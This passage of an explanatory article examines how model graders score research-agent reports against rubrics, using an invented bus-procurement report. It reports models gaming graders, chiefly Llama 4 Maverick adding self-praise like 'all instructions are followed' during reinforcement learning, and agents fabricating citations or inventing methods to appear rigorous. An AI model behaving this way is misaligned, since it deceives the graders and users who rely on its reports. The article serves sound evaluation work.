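Actual error rates vary widely. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three model graders agreed with people on 22% to 49% of the items that the people had marked as met. With such graders, even one must-pass item would reject most good work. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a grader with the opposite bias, which rejected 0.1% of the elements that were present but accepted 10.4% of those that were absent. It would almost never reject a good report by mistake.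 Its 85 errors were also concentrated, with 25 of them on five of the 130 checklist lines.

Strong models make such mistakes too. In one example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 marked an item as unmet because the answer described a software filter but didn't explicitly call it a necessary safeguard. The items most likely to become must-pass items may also be among the hardest to grade. On ResearcherBench, *Autorubric* found that agreement between two graders, measured by kappa, was 0.532 for core items overall but 0.314 for core items in reports from the best system.

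Strict rules also discard information about partial work. The second bus report lost all 6 points of its middle group for naming one risk instead of two. The office could reduce this problem by grouping only items that are useful only together. The costs and the recommendation belong together, but a missing summary doesn't make the sources less useful. Large groups also produce ties, which make it harder to rank several reports. The three groups above allow only eight different scores.

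Some benchmarks soften the must-pass rule. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow company procedures, passes a task only if every item holds, because "a workflow with one violated control is not a mostly-correct workflow". It also reports a result that allows one failure, to separate near misses from complete failures. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the score to zero if one essential item fails or two are only partly met, so a single partly met item doesn't zero the score.

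*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) adds a human check. Experts score each report from 0 to 3 on several dimensions, and a zero on any of them means rejection. A reviewer then compares each zero with the expert's written reason. On the dimensions that call for more judgement, the reviewer raises the zero to 1 if the reason describes a lesser fault. The transport office could add a similar check with little extra work. It would make only the recommendation and one or two other items must-pass, and a person would read the relevant passage whenever one of them failed.

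### When a plain sum is enough

A plain sum works well when each item is useful by itself and no single omission ruins the result. If the office had asked for a list of every city that has tried electric buses, a report with 18 of the 20 cities would be worth about 90% of a complete one. On ResearchQA, whose questions about the scientific literature call for broad answers, the model trained on a plain sum scored 62.9 and the ProRubric model scored 61.1. In writing tasks, training on a plain sum even raised appropriateness by 16 points, which the researchers could not explain.

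A rubric without easy items also leaves less room for compensation. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and law, averages about four items per task, all covering elements the work needs to be complete. A high score there can't come from summaries and source counts, although points for the other items can still make up for one missed essential.

The office can also use the plain sum to compare drafts or find weak sections, and use a stricter rule to decide whether to accept a report. *HANDBOOK.md* similarly records the average score per item for analysis but doesn't use it to rank the agents.

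## Keeping length, formatting and confident tone from raising the score

Every rule for combining items relies on the grader's verdicts, and presentation can change those verdicts even when the substance of a report stays the same. A longer text gives the grader more passages to match against each item. Headings and tables can make a report look thorough, and a sentence that begins "It follows that" can be mistaken for a derivation. The transport office needs to know how much these effects add to a score, because every remedy also lowers the scores of some good reports.

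### What longer answers gain

Suppose a report doesn't meet a certain item, but each page has a 2% chance of containing something that the grader mistakes for what the item requires. If the pages are independent, the chance of a false credit over $n$ pages is

$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

That is about 10% for five pages and 55% for forty. The 2% is invented, but the calculation shows how a grader that is right about almost every page could still award points for length alone.

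Longer reports can also deserve their higher scores, because required facts take up space. In the next invented example, two agents each write two drafts about winter range, and the rubric requires four facts.

| Draft (invented example) | Required facts | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse agent, rough draft | 2 of 4 | 100 | 50% |
| Terse agent, full draft | 4 of 4 | 200 | 100% |
| Wordy agent, rough draft | 2 of 4 | 230 | 50% |
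| Wordy agent, full draft | 4 of 4 | 460 | 100% |

Among the four drafts, the longer ones tend to score higher. But the wordy agent uses 2.3 times as many words without raising its score, because the grader gives credit only for the facts.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 open questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort, and the same six combinations of model and effort level graded all the answers. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the grader. But Claude's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's and scored about the same, 0.875 compared with 0.868. When both models worked at high effort, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and Claude's 538, yet Luna's scored 0.055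 higher.

A medical study seems to contradict this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then graded and ranked all the answers. Doubling an answer's length went with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking and 0.59 in the rubric score. The paper uses two scales for that score, an average from 0 to 5 and a total from 0 to 25, and the table doesn't show which one applies. The 0.59 gain could therefore be 12% of the scale or only about 2%.

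The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Lin compared the average scores of a terse model and a wordy one. Ansari and colleagues adjusted for which model wrote each answer, so their estimate compares a model's longer answers with its shorter ones. The longer answers probably contain more content, as the terse agent's full draft does. Their five criteria also included completeness, the quality of sources and how easily a reader could verify the answer. The physicians' review was still unfinished, so nobody could say how much of the 0.59 the longer answers deserved.

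In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) told two models to give concise, ordinary or detailed answers to the same 406 clinical cases. The median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max. Scores rose too, by about 0.058 per 1,000 characters on a scale from 0 to 1. However, a model told to give more detail also adds facts, so this experiment still can't separate the effect of padding from the effect of completeness.

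Tests disagree on whether adding text without relevant content raises the score. In Wang and colleagues' test, padding financial reports did not detectably raise their scores. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues required the grader to cite a passage each time it gave credit.

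### Why short exam answers don't settle it

Lin's answers were at most a paragraph long. A grader can read all of a 500-character answer closely, and an answer that short has little room for chance matches. In a forty-page report, the grader has to find the relevant passage first and may stop at one that only looks relevant.

Most of Lin's questions also came with an official answer. When Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept that answer, the graders agreed with each other as well as before. Without the official answer, scores rose by 0.074 and agreement fell from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means the graders are interchangeable. Someone delegating work usually has no official answer. Lin's finding that wordiness did not raise scores comes from grading with the full rubrics, and no human marker checked the scores.

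Evidence from long reports is more reassuring. *DEER* found almost no correlation between length and score across 800 of them. Padding could still have raised scores if the longer reports were weaker in other ways, but this result makes a large effect less likely.

### Layout and familiar style

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether graders favour a text that looks like the reference answer they were given. A model rewrote each text to copy the reference's structure and typical phrases, and was told not to change the meaning. Five models then graded the texts. The ranges below run from the least to the most affected grader.

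| What counts as a changed verdict | Unedited text | Text restyled like the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: the grader no longer locates an error it had found | 8–27% | 27–55% |
| Creative writing: the score rises by at least 0.5 | 4–19% | 12–28% |
| Role-playing: the score rises by at least 10 | 4–15% | 12–33% |

Graders are inconsistent even without edits, so the figures for unedited text are above zero. GPT-4o-mini changed most in mathematics, from 8% to 55%. Li and colleagues attribute the effect partly to phrases such as "therefore" and "let x be", which made a flawed solution look rigorous. In role-playing, two of the five graders showed no increase. The graders date from 2024 and 2025, and the rewriting model may sometimes have accidentally changed the content.

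If the transport office showed the grader an earlier, excellent report as a model, an agent could raise its score by copying that report's headings and phrases. The office can avoid this by working out what made the earlier report good and writing those features as rubric items.

Good presentation can also raise a report's marks on other criteria. Li and colleagues found a halo effect, in which graders gave similar marks on several criteria even when the text was weaker on one of them. A report with excellent tables could therefore get a generous mark for its analysis. Grading each criterion separately can reduce this effect, but it can also lead graders to report faults that aren't there. In a test on dialogues with known faults, graders that considered all the criteria together never found more than about 15 faults, however many there were. Grading one criterion at a time removed that limit,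 but the graders then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none.

Graders also respond to a style close to their own. In Ansari and colleagues' main experiment, models ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than other models ranked them. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own 2.94 places higher. The graders weren't told which model wrote each answer, and the bias was about as large with a rubric (1.22) as without one (1.26). Showing them the names reduced it slightly. Hiding which agent wrote a report therefore does little to prevent this bias, and the office would do better to use a grader from a different company than the agent's.

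Poor presentation can also lower a score too much. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found that open models often marked grammar and writing conventions in student essays more harshly than human raters did. If the office cares about the language, the rubric should score it as a separate item with a small weight, so that clumsy sentences don't lower the mark for a sound cost comparison.

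### Answers that praise themselves

The most direct way to use confident wording is to tell the grader that the work is good. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using rubric verdicts as the reward. Early on, the model began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the grader into giving credit. The model in *OPD Before RL* did much the same.

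He and colleagues added two items to every rubric. One required a clean answer, without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other required a complete answer, with no sentence cut off at the end. The model earned its reward only if it met every item, so an answer that praised itself earned nothing. They report that the two items solved the problem, and that when they left the items out, the self-praise came back and some answers became too long. They based this comparison on reading examples and gave no counts. They had also trained the grader on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 (F1) and, they say, made it harder to mislead.

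The office could add an item like the first, but an item against "comments about the report itself" would lower the score for useful comments as well as empty ones like "This report presents a comprehensive and rigorous analysis." For example, the office needs comments such as "The comparison leaves out battery replacement because the maker gave no price." A better item would forbid claims about the report's quality or its compliance with the brief, and expressly allow statements about methods, omissions and limits.

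### HealthBench Professional's deduction for length

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional builds on HealthBench and covers medical consultations, writing and research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. It adjusts each answer's score for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

$$s_{\text{len}}=s-0.0000294\,(\ell-2000)$$

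where $s$ is the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\ell$ is the length of the answer in characters. Every 500 characters above 2,000 cost 0.0147. A 6,000-character answer that scores 0.60 on the rubric loses 0.0000294 × 4,000, or about 0.118, and ends at 0.48. A 1,000-character answer gains 0.029. *MDIA* (2026) gives the same rate and cites an appendix to OpenAI's paper for it. In *InclusionMed* (2026), the adjustment applies to every grade before averaging, and only the final average is kept within the benchmark's range.

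The choice of rate can change which model scores higher. For HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult HealthBench questions, *KMed-31B Technical Report* uses 0.0000784 per character, more than twice as much. After the adjustment, KMed-31B scores 25.25 out of 100 with answers averaging about 4,100 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41.21 with answers averaging about 1,700. Without the adjustment, KMed-31B would lead by roughly 42 to 39.

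*MDIA* shows how a developer can respond to such a rule. The developers of its medical question-answering system, all employees of the company that sells it, told the system to cut filler but keep doses, thresholds and warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the score rose from 0.617 to 0.627. The length adjustment alone should have added 0.047, so if both scores include it, the rubric score must have fallen by about 0.036. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the score fell from 0.677 to 0.659. Both reported changes are smaller than the statistical uncertainty of about 0.023 in each score, and neither is evidence that the shorter answers were better.

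In the same data, answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000 and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. The developers attribute the low scores to missing facts. An agent that shortens its answers too much therefore loses more than the adjustment adds. But the formula adds almost 0.06 to the score of an empty answer, or almost 0.16 at the rate for HealthBench Hard.

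### Limits and adjustments for reports

HealthBench Professional's rate deducts too much for a long report. If the bus report had 60,000 characters, it would lose 1.7 on a scale that only goes up to 1. The office would need to set its own rate and normal length. It could follow Zhao and colleagues and have an agent write concise and detailed versions of the same report, then measure how many points each extra 1,000 characters adds. But part of that gain is deserved, so deducting all of it would penalize a report for covering more. An adjustment is most useful for comparing several reports on the same brief, where the office can also check whether the ranking stays the same at a lower rate.

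For a single report, a length limit is simpler, and the agent can plan for it. A strict limit fails a report that is one word over. *MaXIFE* (2025), a test of whether models follow instructions in several languages, lowers the score gradually instead:

$$\text{score}=\max\left(0,\;1-20R^2\right)$$

Here $R$ is the overrun as a share of the limit. With a limit of 100 words, an answer of 105 words scores 0.95, one of 120 words scores 0.2, and one of 123 words or more scores zero. In the bus example, the office could limit the main text to 6,000 words and exclude the cost tables, assumptions and sources. Counting those sections would give the agent a reason to cut material the office needs to check its work.

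Minimum lengths are riskier, since an agent can always reach one by padding. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a text-recognition system, also reports that subtracting points for short output can give an empty page a better score than half a page. The system's scoring instead multiplies the content scores by a factor, so a page without content gains nothing.

A length limit prevents excess length from earning points, but it can't make the agent choose what matters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, shortening the answers did not restore their appropriateness.

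### Formatting, concision and stated uncertainty

The office can remove bold type, decorative headings and colour before grading so that they don't affect the score. It should keep the tables that hold data. If the cost table becomes a string of numbers, the grader may be unable to tell which total belongs to diesel, and the report would then lose points on its clearest evidence. The grader should get the formatted report for items about presentation and the plain text for all other items. Removing formatting still leaves phrases like "therefore" and "it follows that", which can make a conclusion sound better supported than it is, so the grader also needs a derivation item that makes it check whether the conclusion follows.

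An item that requires the report to be "concise" leaves the grader to decide how much is too much. The office could instead write: "Every section of the main text contains a figure, a reason or a risk that the recommendation or its stated limits depend on." A page on the general history of electric buses would fail this item. A short explanation of charging that councillors need to follow the argument could also fail, unless the office makes an exception for such background. A penalty for repetition needs an exception too, because an executive summary is supposed to repeat the main findings.

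Items on uncertainty address the ordinary kind of overconfidence, in which the agent presents an estimate as a fact. "Acknowledges uncertainty" would be only a topic item, so the office could write this instead (invented):

> For each cost the agent estimated, the report gives a range, explains where the range comes from, and states whether the recommendation is the same at both ends.

In the invented cost table, diesel costs €0.60 per km to run. If the plausible range is €0.57 to €0.64, the diesel total runs from €660,400 to €710,800. The electric total of €696,000 falls within that range, so the agent can't say which option is cheaper without a better estimate of the running cost. An agent that gave only a single figure for diesel would fail this item, however confidently it wrote.

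The item applies only to estimates because a general requirement to hedge would penalize justified confidence. The city knows it runs 200 buses, so calling that figure "approximate" would make a report less accurate. The item requires an explanation of where the range comes from because the agent could otherwise make the range so wide that it can't be wrong. In the actual rubric, the office would split this item too and put most of the weight on how the range affects the recommendation.

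## How citation requirements are met with fabricated or unsupporting sources

A grader can check the bus rubric's item on citing at least 15 sources just by counting them. Suppose the report states that an electric bus has a range of about 190 km at −10 °C and cites one source for it. That source could be any of the following (all invented):

| Level | The cited source | Check that detects it |
|---|---|---|
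| 1. Does not exist | A test report whose address leads nowhere | Open the address, look for an archived copy, search for the title |
| 2. Exists but is off topic | A page on the manufacturer's history | Read the title and the opening |
| 3. On topic but silent on the claim | An article on electric buses in winter that gives no range | Search the whole source for the claim |
| 4. Contradicts the claim | A test that measured 140 km at −10 °C | Find the passage and compare its figure, unit and conditions with the claim |
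| 5. Supports the claim | A test that measured 190 km at −10 °C with the heating on | The same comparison |

All five count equally towards the fifteen. A program can do most of the first check in seconds. Confirming that a source doesn't address the claim takes the longest, because a reader has to go through the entire source instead of stopping at a passage that supports or contradicts the claim. A contradicting source may do the most harm if nobody opens it, since the citation then makes a wrong figure look verified.

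### Invented addresses and dead links

A dead link in an agent's report may point to a source the agent invented or to a real page that has since disappeared. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates the two cases with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The paper's program requests each cited address and, if the request fails, looks for an archived copy. A copy from any date means the address was once real. If there is no copy, the program counts the address as fabricated.

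They applied this to ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that had answered the DeepResearch Bench questions. Two were research agents, and the other eight were models that search the web and answer directly.

| System | Links per question | Fabricated | Dead but once real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
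| Eight models with search | 3.0–24.3 | 3.0–8.8% | 0–5.2% |

Gemini's average report thus contained about 15 fabricated links, enough to meet the office's item without any real sources. The two agents together fabricated 10.7% of their links, and the eight models 4.8%. But Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, so the 10.7% mostly reflects Gemini. OpenAI's agent fabricated a smaller share than six of the eight models.

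Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they didn't count pages that block automated visits as failures. But gaps in the archive can raise the rates, because the program counts a real page as fabricated if it vanished before the archive saved it. The program also counts a wrong address for a real article as fabricated. A delegator should therefore search for the title of a source labeled "fabricated" before accusing the agent of inventing it.

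The archive had no record of any of the failed addresses from four of OpenAI's models with search. An agent that copies addresses from search results would probably pick up some pages that have since disappeared, so this pattern suggests that the models made these addresses up. However, each model supplied only about 300 to 400 links.

In a second test, with expert questions from 32 fields, the model that cited the fewest links also had the lowest failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7 links per question, and 4.2% of them failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28.3, of which 9.4% failed, and GPT-5.1 gave 46.4, of which 8.5% failed. Three models are too few to establish a trend. Claude's links failed more often in healthcare and medicine (17.4%) than in mathematics (4.0%).

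At these rates, the office would reject a large share of reports under the must-pass condition that every source exists, unless the agent checked its links before handing over the work. If each link has a 3.5% chance of being fabricated, independently of the others, a report with 15 links has a 41% chance of containing at least one fabricated link. At 13.3%, the chance is 88%.

### Checking links before delivery

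Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a small program that an agent can run while it writes. It labels each web address as live, dead with an archived copy, likely fabricated, or unknown. "Unknown" covers sites that block automated visits and most other errors. The researchers gave three models the program and 435 of the expert questions, and let the models correct their citations over several rounds.

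Rao and colleagues report that the share of links that didn't work fell below 1% for three models: from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their breakdown of GPT-5.1's final answers doesn't fit that claim, since it lists 0.6% of links as dead and another 1.8% as likely fabricated. Between 10% and 20% of each model's links remained unknown. When the researchers opened 600 unknown links from their earlier test in a real browser, 89% led to working sites, though many restricted access.

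The agent also has to act on the results. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, and 48 fabricated addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

An agent can also pass this check by replacing a fabricated address with any page that loads. In the bus report, replacing the nonexistent test report with the page on the manufacturer's history would raise the citation from level 1 to level 2 and change its label from "likely fabricated" to "live". Rao and colleagues measured whether the addresses existed, not whether the pages supported the claims.

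### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

A successful request shows that a website returned something at that address. The program doesn't compare the page with the claim, so it would give the same result whether the report said 190 km or 900 km.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the levels separately. They ran a research agent on 14 models, with questions from two benchmarks, and used a program to pair each claim in the agent's reports with the page cited for it. They checked whether each page loaded, then had a model judge whether it was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows six of the 14 models.

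| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the cited page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. An agent that finds its links by searching the topic will mostly have working, relevant ones before it writes anything, but whether those pages support its claims depends on what it then writes.

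Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on the agent's tool calls, such as searches. The percentages show how often the cited page supported the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by an average of 42 percentage points between the lowest and highest limits, while at least 92% of links still worked and at least 92% of pages were still on topic. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts from different sources when they have too many to combine. That is plausible, but most of GPT-5.4's decline is at the two ends of the table, and its support fell by only 9 points between 10 and 100 calls. An agent limited to two calls can't find many sources, so the first row is probably based on few citations.

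If the explanation is right, an item that requires a minimum number of sources could make the citations worse, because it gives the agent a reason to search more widely and cite more of what it finds.

### What the support score counts as a failure

When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues assign it to every preceding sentence in that passage that has no citation of its own. Take this invented passage:

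> Winter range decides how many of its buses the city can replace now. At −10 °C, the electric model has a range of about 190 km (source: winter road test). Most of the city's buses drive less than that in a day.

The road test supports only the last sentence. The first comes from the city's own records and the second is the agent's reasoning, but the procedure checks both against the road test, so the passage scores one out of three even though the agent used its source correctly. A model that cites once per paragraph can therefore score lower than one that cites every sentence, even if it uses its sources equally well. This could also explain some of the decline with more searching, if the agent wrote longer passages between citations when it searched more.

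The procedure also judges each claim against one source at a time, so a sentence that takes a price from one page and a range from another can fail against both. The support check gives 1 if the page supports the claim or is consistent with it, and 0 if the page contradicts the claim, doesn't contain it or leaves the model uncertain. A delegator has good reason to be this cautious about a claim that nobody could confirm. But because the zeros combine levels 3 and 4 with the uncertain cases, a support rate of 48% doesn't mean that the other 52% of claims are false, or even contradicted by their sources.

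Other choices make the score too generous. "Consistent with" is a weaker standard than "supports", and a claim with no citation after it is not tested. The researchers calibrated the support check by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which did not use the rule about preceding sentences, found that sources supported statements more often. It asked research agents for surveys of scientific literature and checked only statements that carried their own citation link. In July 2025, the source matched the statement in 78.9% of cases for OpenAI's agent and 72.9% for Google's. The tasks, systems and judge differed from those in the later study, so the rule may explain only part of the gap.

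In one reported case that would be easy to miss, OpenAI's agent credited a training method to "Kulkarni et al." and linked to a paper that describes the method but has no author named Kulkarni. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro linked a claim about counting bus passengers to a plausible address on a research site that didn't exist.

Citations also didn't show which claims were most likely to be true. The agents' uncited statements were correct 92% to 96% of the time, according to web checks by two models. The match rate measures agreement with a particular source rather than truth, so a true claim can still fail to match its source.

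The companies have released newer models since these tests. Those models may have better rates, but newer models aren't always better. In Onweller and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 had a lower support rate than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower one than Claude Opus 4.5.

An agent may cite a source that supports its claim without having used that source to reach it. Rao and colleagues cite Wallat and colleagues (2024), who found that up to 57% of citations in some answers were "post-rationalized", meaning that the model wrote a claim from memory and then attached a document that matched it. An agent that works this way on the bus report can find support for 190 km without noticing the tests that measured less.

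### Where in a pipeline the errors arise

Many research agents consist of several agents that pass text to one another. A searcher summarises pages, a researcher combines the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report from them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors by comparing each agent's sentences only with the material that agent received. It distinguishes four errors, shown here with invented examples.

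| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The notes give no winter range, but the orchestrator writes 190 km |
| Reliance on uncited input | The notes give 190 km without a source, and the orchestrator repeats it |
| Uncited output | The notes cite a road test for 190 km, and the orchestrator drops the citation |
| Insufficient citations | The orchestrator combines facts from two sources and cites only one |

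One study examined three open-source systems on 20 tasks: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which runs entirely on a small model. Summaries of one page at a time were the most reliable, with mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's searcher summarised all the pages from a search together, and 62.0% of its sentences contained a mistake. The rate was 70.8% in the notes AI-Q's researcher wrote from such material.

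Many of these mistakes never reached the final report. Of the errors that did, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. Of the claims that needed a citation, 58.7% had a supporting one in AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit.

Those low figures have different causes in different systems. About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator, and 99% of those by MS-Agent's, were citation errors, in which the material the orchestrator had received supported the sentence but the reference was missing or incomplete. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers can't open. A delegator could ask such a system for the missing sources and might get them. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and its orchestrator repeatedly cited real sources for precise statistics it had invented. Its reports still scored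 about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality.

The researchers then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One replaced its researcher agent's notes with direct extracts from the pages, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of properly cited claims from 64.5% to about 70%, with no loss of overall quality. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The tracing method's verdicts matched those of human annotators for only 76% of 50 test sentences.

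### Inventing content to appear rigorous

Agents also invent methods and technical terms, which can help a report meet rubric items about its approach. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used language models and human experts to sort the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. The most common, at 18.95% of all failures, was "strategic content fabrication", in which an agent produces professional-sounding terms, methods or references with no factual basis. In the bus report, this could be a "weighted fleet-resilience analysis" that the agent mentions but never carried out.

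The 19% figure is a share of failures, not the share of reports that contained fabrications. The word "strategic" also implies an intent to deceive, which finished reports can't establish. An agent may produce a method section simply because such reports usually have one. Fabrication tended to occur alongside poor retrieval, which would fit an agent filling in what it had failed to find.

Zhang and colleagues also scored each system against a checklist of three to five items per task, covering structure, analytical depth and use of evidence. The English version of the MiroFlow agent had the highest pass rate, 72.2%, but a citation accuracy of only 22.7%. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research passed 57.5% of the items and had the highest citation accuracy, 66.0%. A delegator who chose between these two by checklist score would have picked the one with far less accurate citations.

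### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which people can lose welfare payments if they don't meet certain obligations. The contract, worth about A$440,000, required Deloitte to compare the framework's computer system with the law and policy, and to recommend improvements. The department later wrote that it had expected "expert advice underpinned by clear evidence". Consultants did the work with some help from AI, but the client had to judge the finished report just as it would if an agent had worked alone.

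Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, had footnotes and a reference list in the usual academic style. Accounting Times reported that Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited his colleagues with works they hadn't written. A journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* raised the problem with the department and Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after the report's date.

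In an enquiry that the department has released, the journalist listed two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that don't exist. The report cited one of them on five pages. The journalist also listed a journal article that appeared not to exist, and a real article by Terry Carney that the report cited under a false title. The report used Carney's article to justify principles of software design, but the journalist objected that the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. So at least two of these sources were at level 1, and Carney's article may have belonged at level 2, 3 or 4.

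A link checker wouldn't have caught these sources, because the footnotes quoted in the enquiry gave a publisher or journal but no web address. Someone would have had to search for the titles in a library catalogue or on the publisher's site.

Deloitte explained in a letter, which the Department of Finance has released, that its staff had given AI tools the source list and draft citations and told them to "complete and format" the citations according to a style guide. Staff had also used the tools to shorten a summary of a court case. A review of the output corrected some errors and missed others. The false references entered the text during the last stage of writing, as they did with the orchestrators.

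Deloitte said in its letter that it had told the employment department the cause of the errors. The department replied that nobody had told it that AI tools were the cause, and demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a statement by the Australian Greens party, reports that officials confirmed the refund at a Senate hearing.

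Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September and said that the changes didn't affect its findings or recommendations. The corrections included the summary of the court case. The department published the new version on 3 October and described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The news site Region counted more than a dozen errors that had been removed. The department's page for the review shows that it issued another version, with further corrections, on 3 February 2026.

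## Writing items that tie each claim to its source

Unlike a count of sources, an evidence-linked item gives points only when the report identifies the passage or source that establishes a claim and the grader has checked it. For the running cost, the original rubric required only that the report "states the running cost per km". The transport office could replace that with this item (invented):

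> The report states the running cost of an electric bus in euros per km. For every figure behind that cost, the table of sources gives the source, the exact sentence or table cell, and any calculation. The grader opens each source, finds the passage, and compares its figure, unit and conditions with the claim. The grader then repeats any calculation.

This is a compound item, but its steps are useful only together, so the grader should record a result for each step and award the points only if all pass.

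### The table of claims and sources

The agent hands over a table like this one with its report. All the entries are invented.

| Claim in the report | Source | Exact passage | Calculation | Grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An electric bus costs €0.30 per km to run | Another city's fleet report; this city's electricity contract | "Electric, 12 m: 1.2 kWh/km, maintenance €0.12/km"; "Night tariff: €0.15/kWh" | 1.2 × 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.30 | Pass |
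| A diesel bus costs €0.60 per km to run | This city's accounts for last year | "Fuel and maintenance: €7.2 million"; "Distance: 12.0 million km" | 7.2 ÷ 12.0 = 0.60 | Pass |
| An electric bus costs €480,000 with its charger | A neighbouring city's tender result | "€480,000 per bus, excluding chargers" | None | Fail: the price leaves out the charger |

All the sources exist and are on topic, so a link checker would report no errors. But if a charger costs €30,000 per bus, the electric total rises from €696,000 to €726,000, and diesel's cost advantage grows from €14,000 to €44,000.

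The table for the cost comparison needs only six rows, one for each input, rather than a row for every sentence. The agent should fill in each row when it finds the figure, not look for a matching source afterwards.

Evidence-linked grading relies on two links, one from a claim in the report to an outside source and one from the grader's verdict to a passage in the report. Either link can be wrong when the other is right. A grader can accurately quote the report's sentence about the €480,000 even though that sentence misstates the tender. Or the report can correctly document its claim about winter range, but the grader credits the item because of an unrelated sentence about cold weather.

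### From the claim to the source

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, made the link to outside sources part of the reward for training search agents. Developers usually train these agents on difficult questions with short answers and reward only the right answer, so an agent can follow the last few clues and guess the rest. One question asked which body took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. It described the road through a chain of clues that included a charity, a hospital, the hospital's city, a bus station and a highway. An agent rewarded only for right answers identified the road and answered correctly, but never worked out that the city was Kingston, Ontario. In its notes it had guessed Ottawa or St. Paul.

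Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, starts by having a model split the question into single statements with blanks for the unknown names, such as "hospital X is in city Y". It then applies three checks to the agent's answer:

1. A judge model looks for the name that belongs in each blank. A statement stays in only if the answer explicitly names everything in it.
2. A program collects what the agent retrieved from the pages it cited, up to a maximum of 20 pages. The judge credits a statement only if this material fully supports it.
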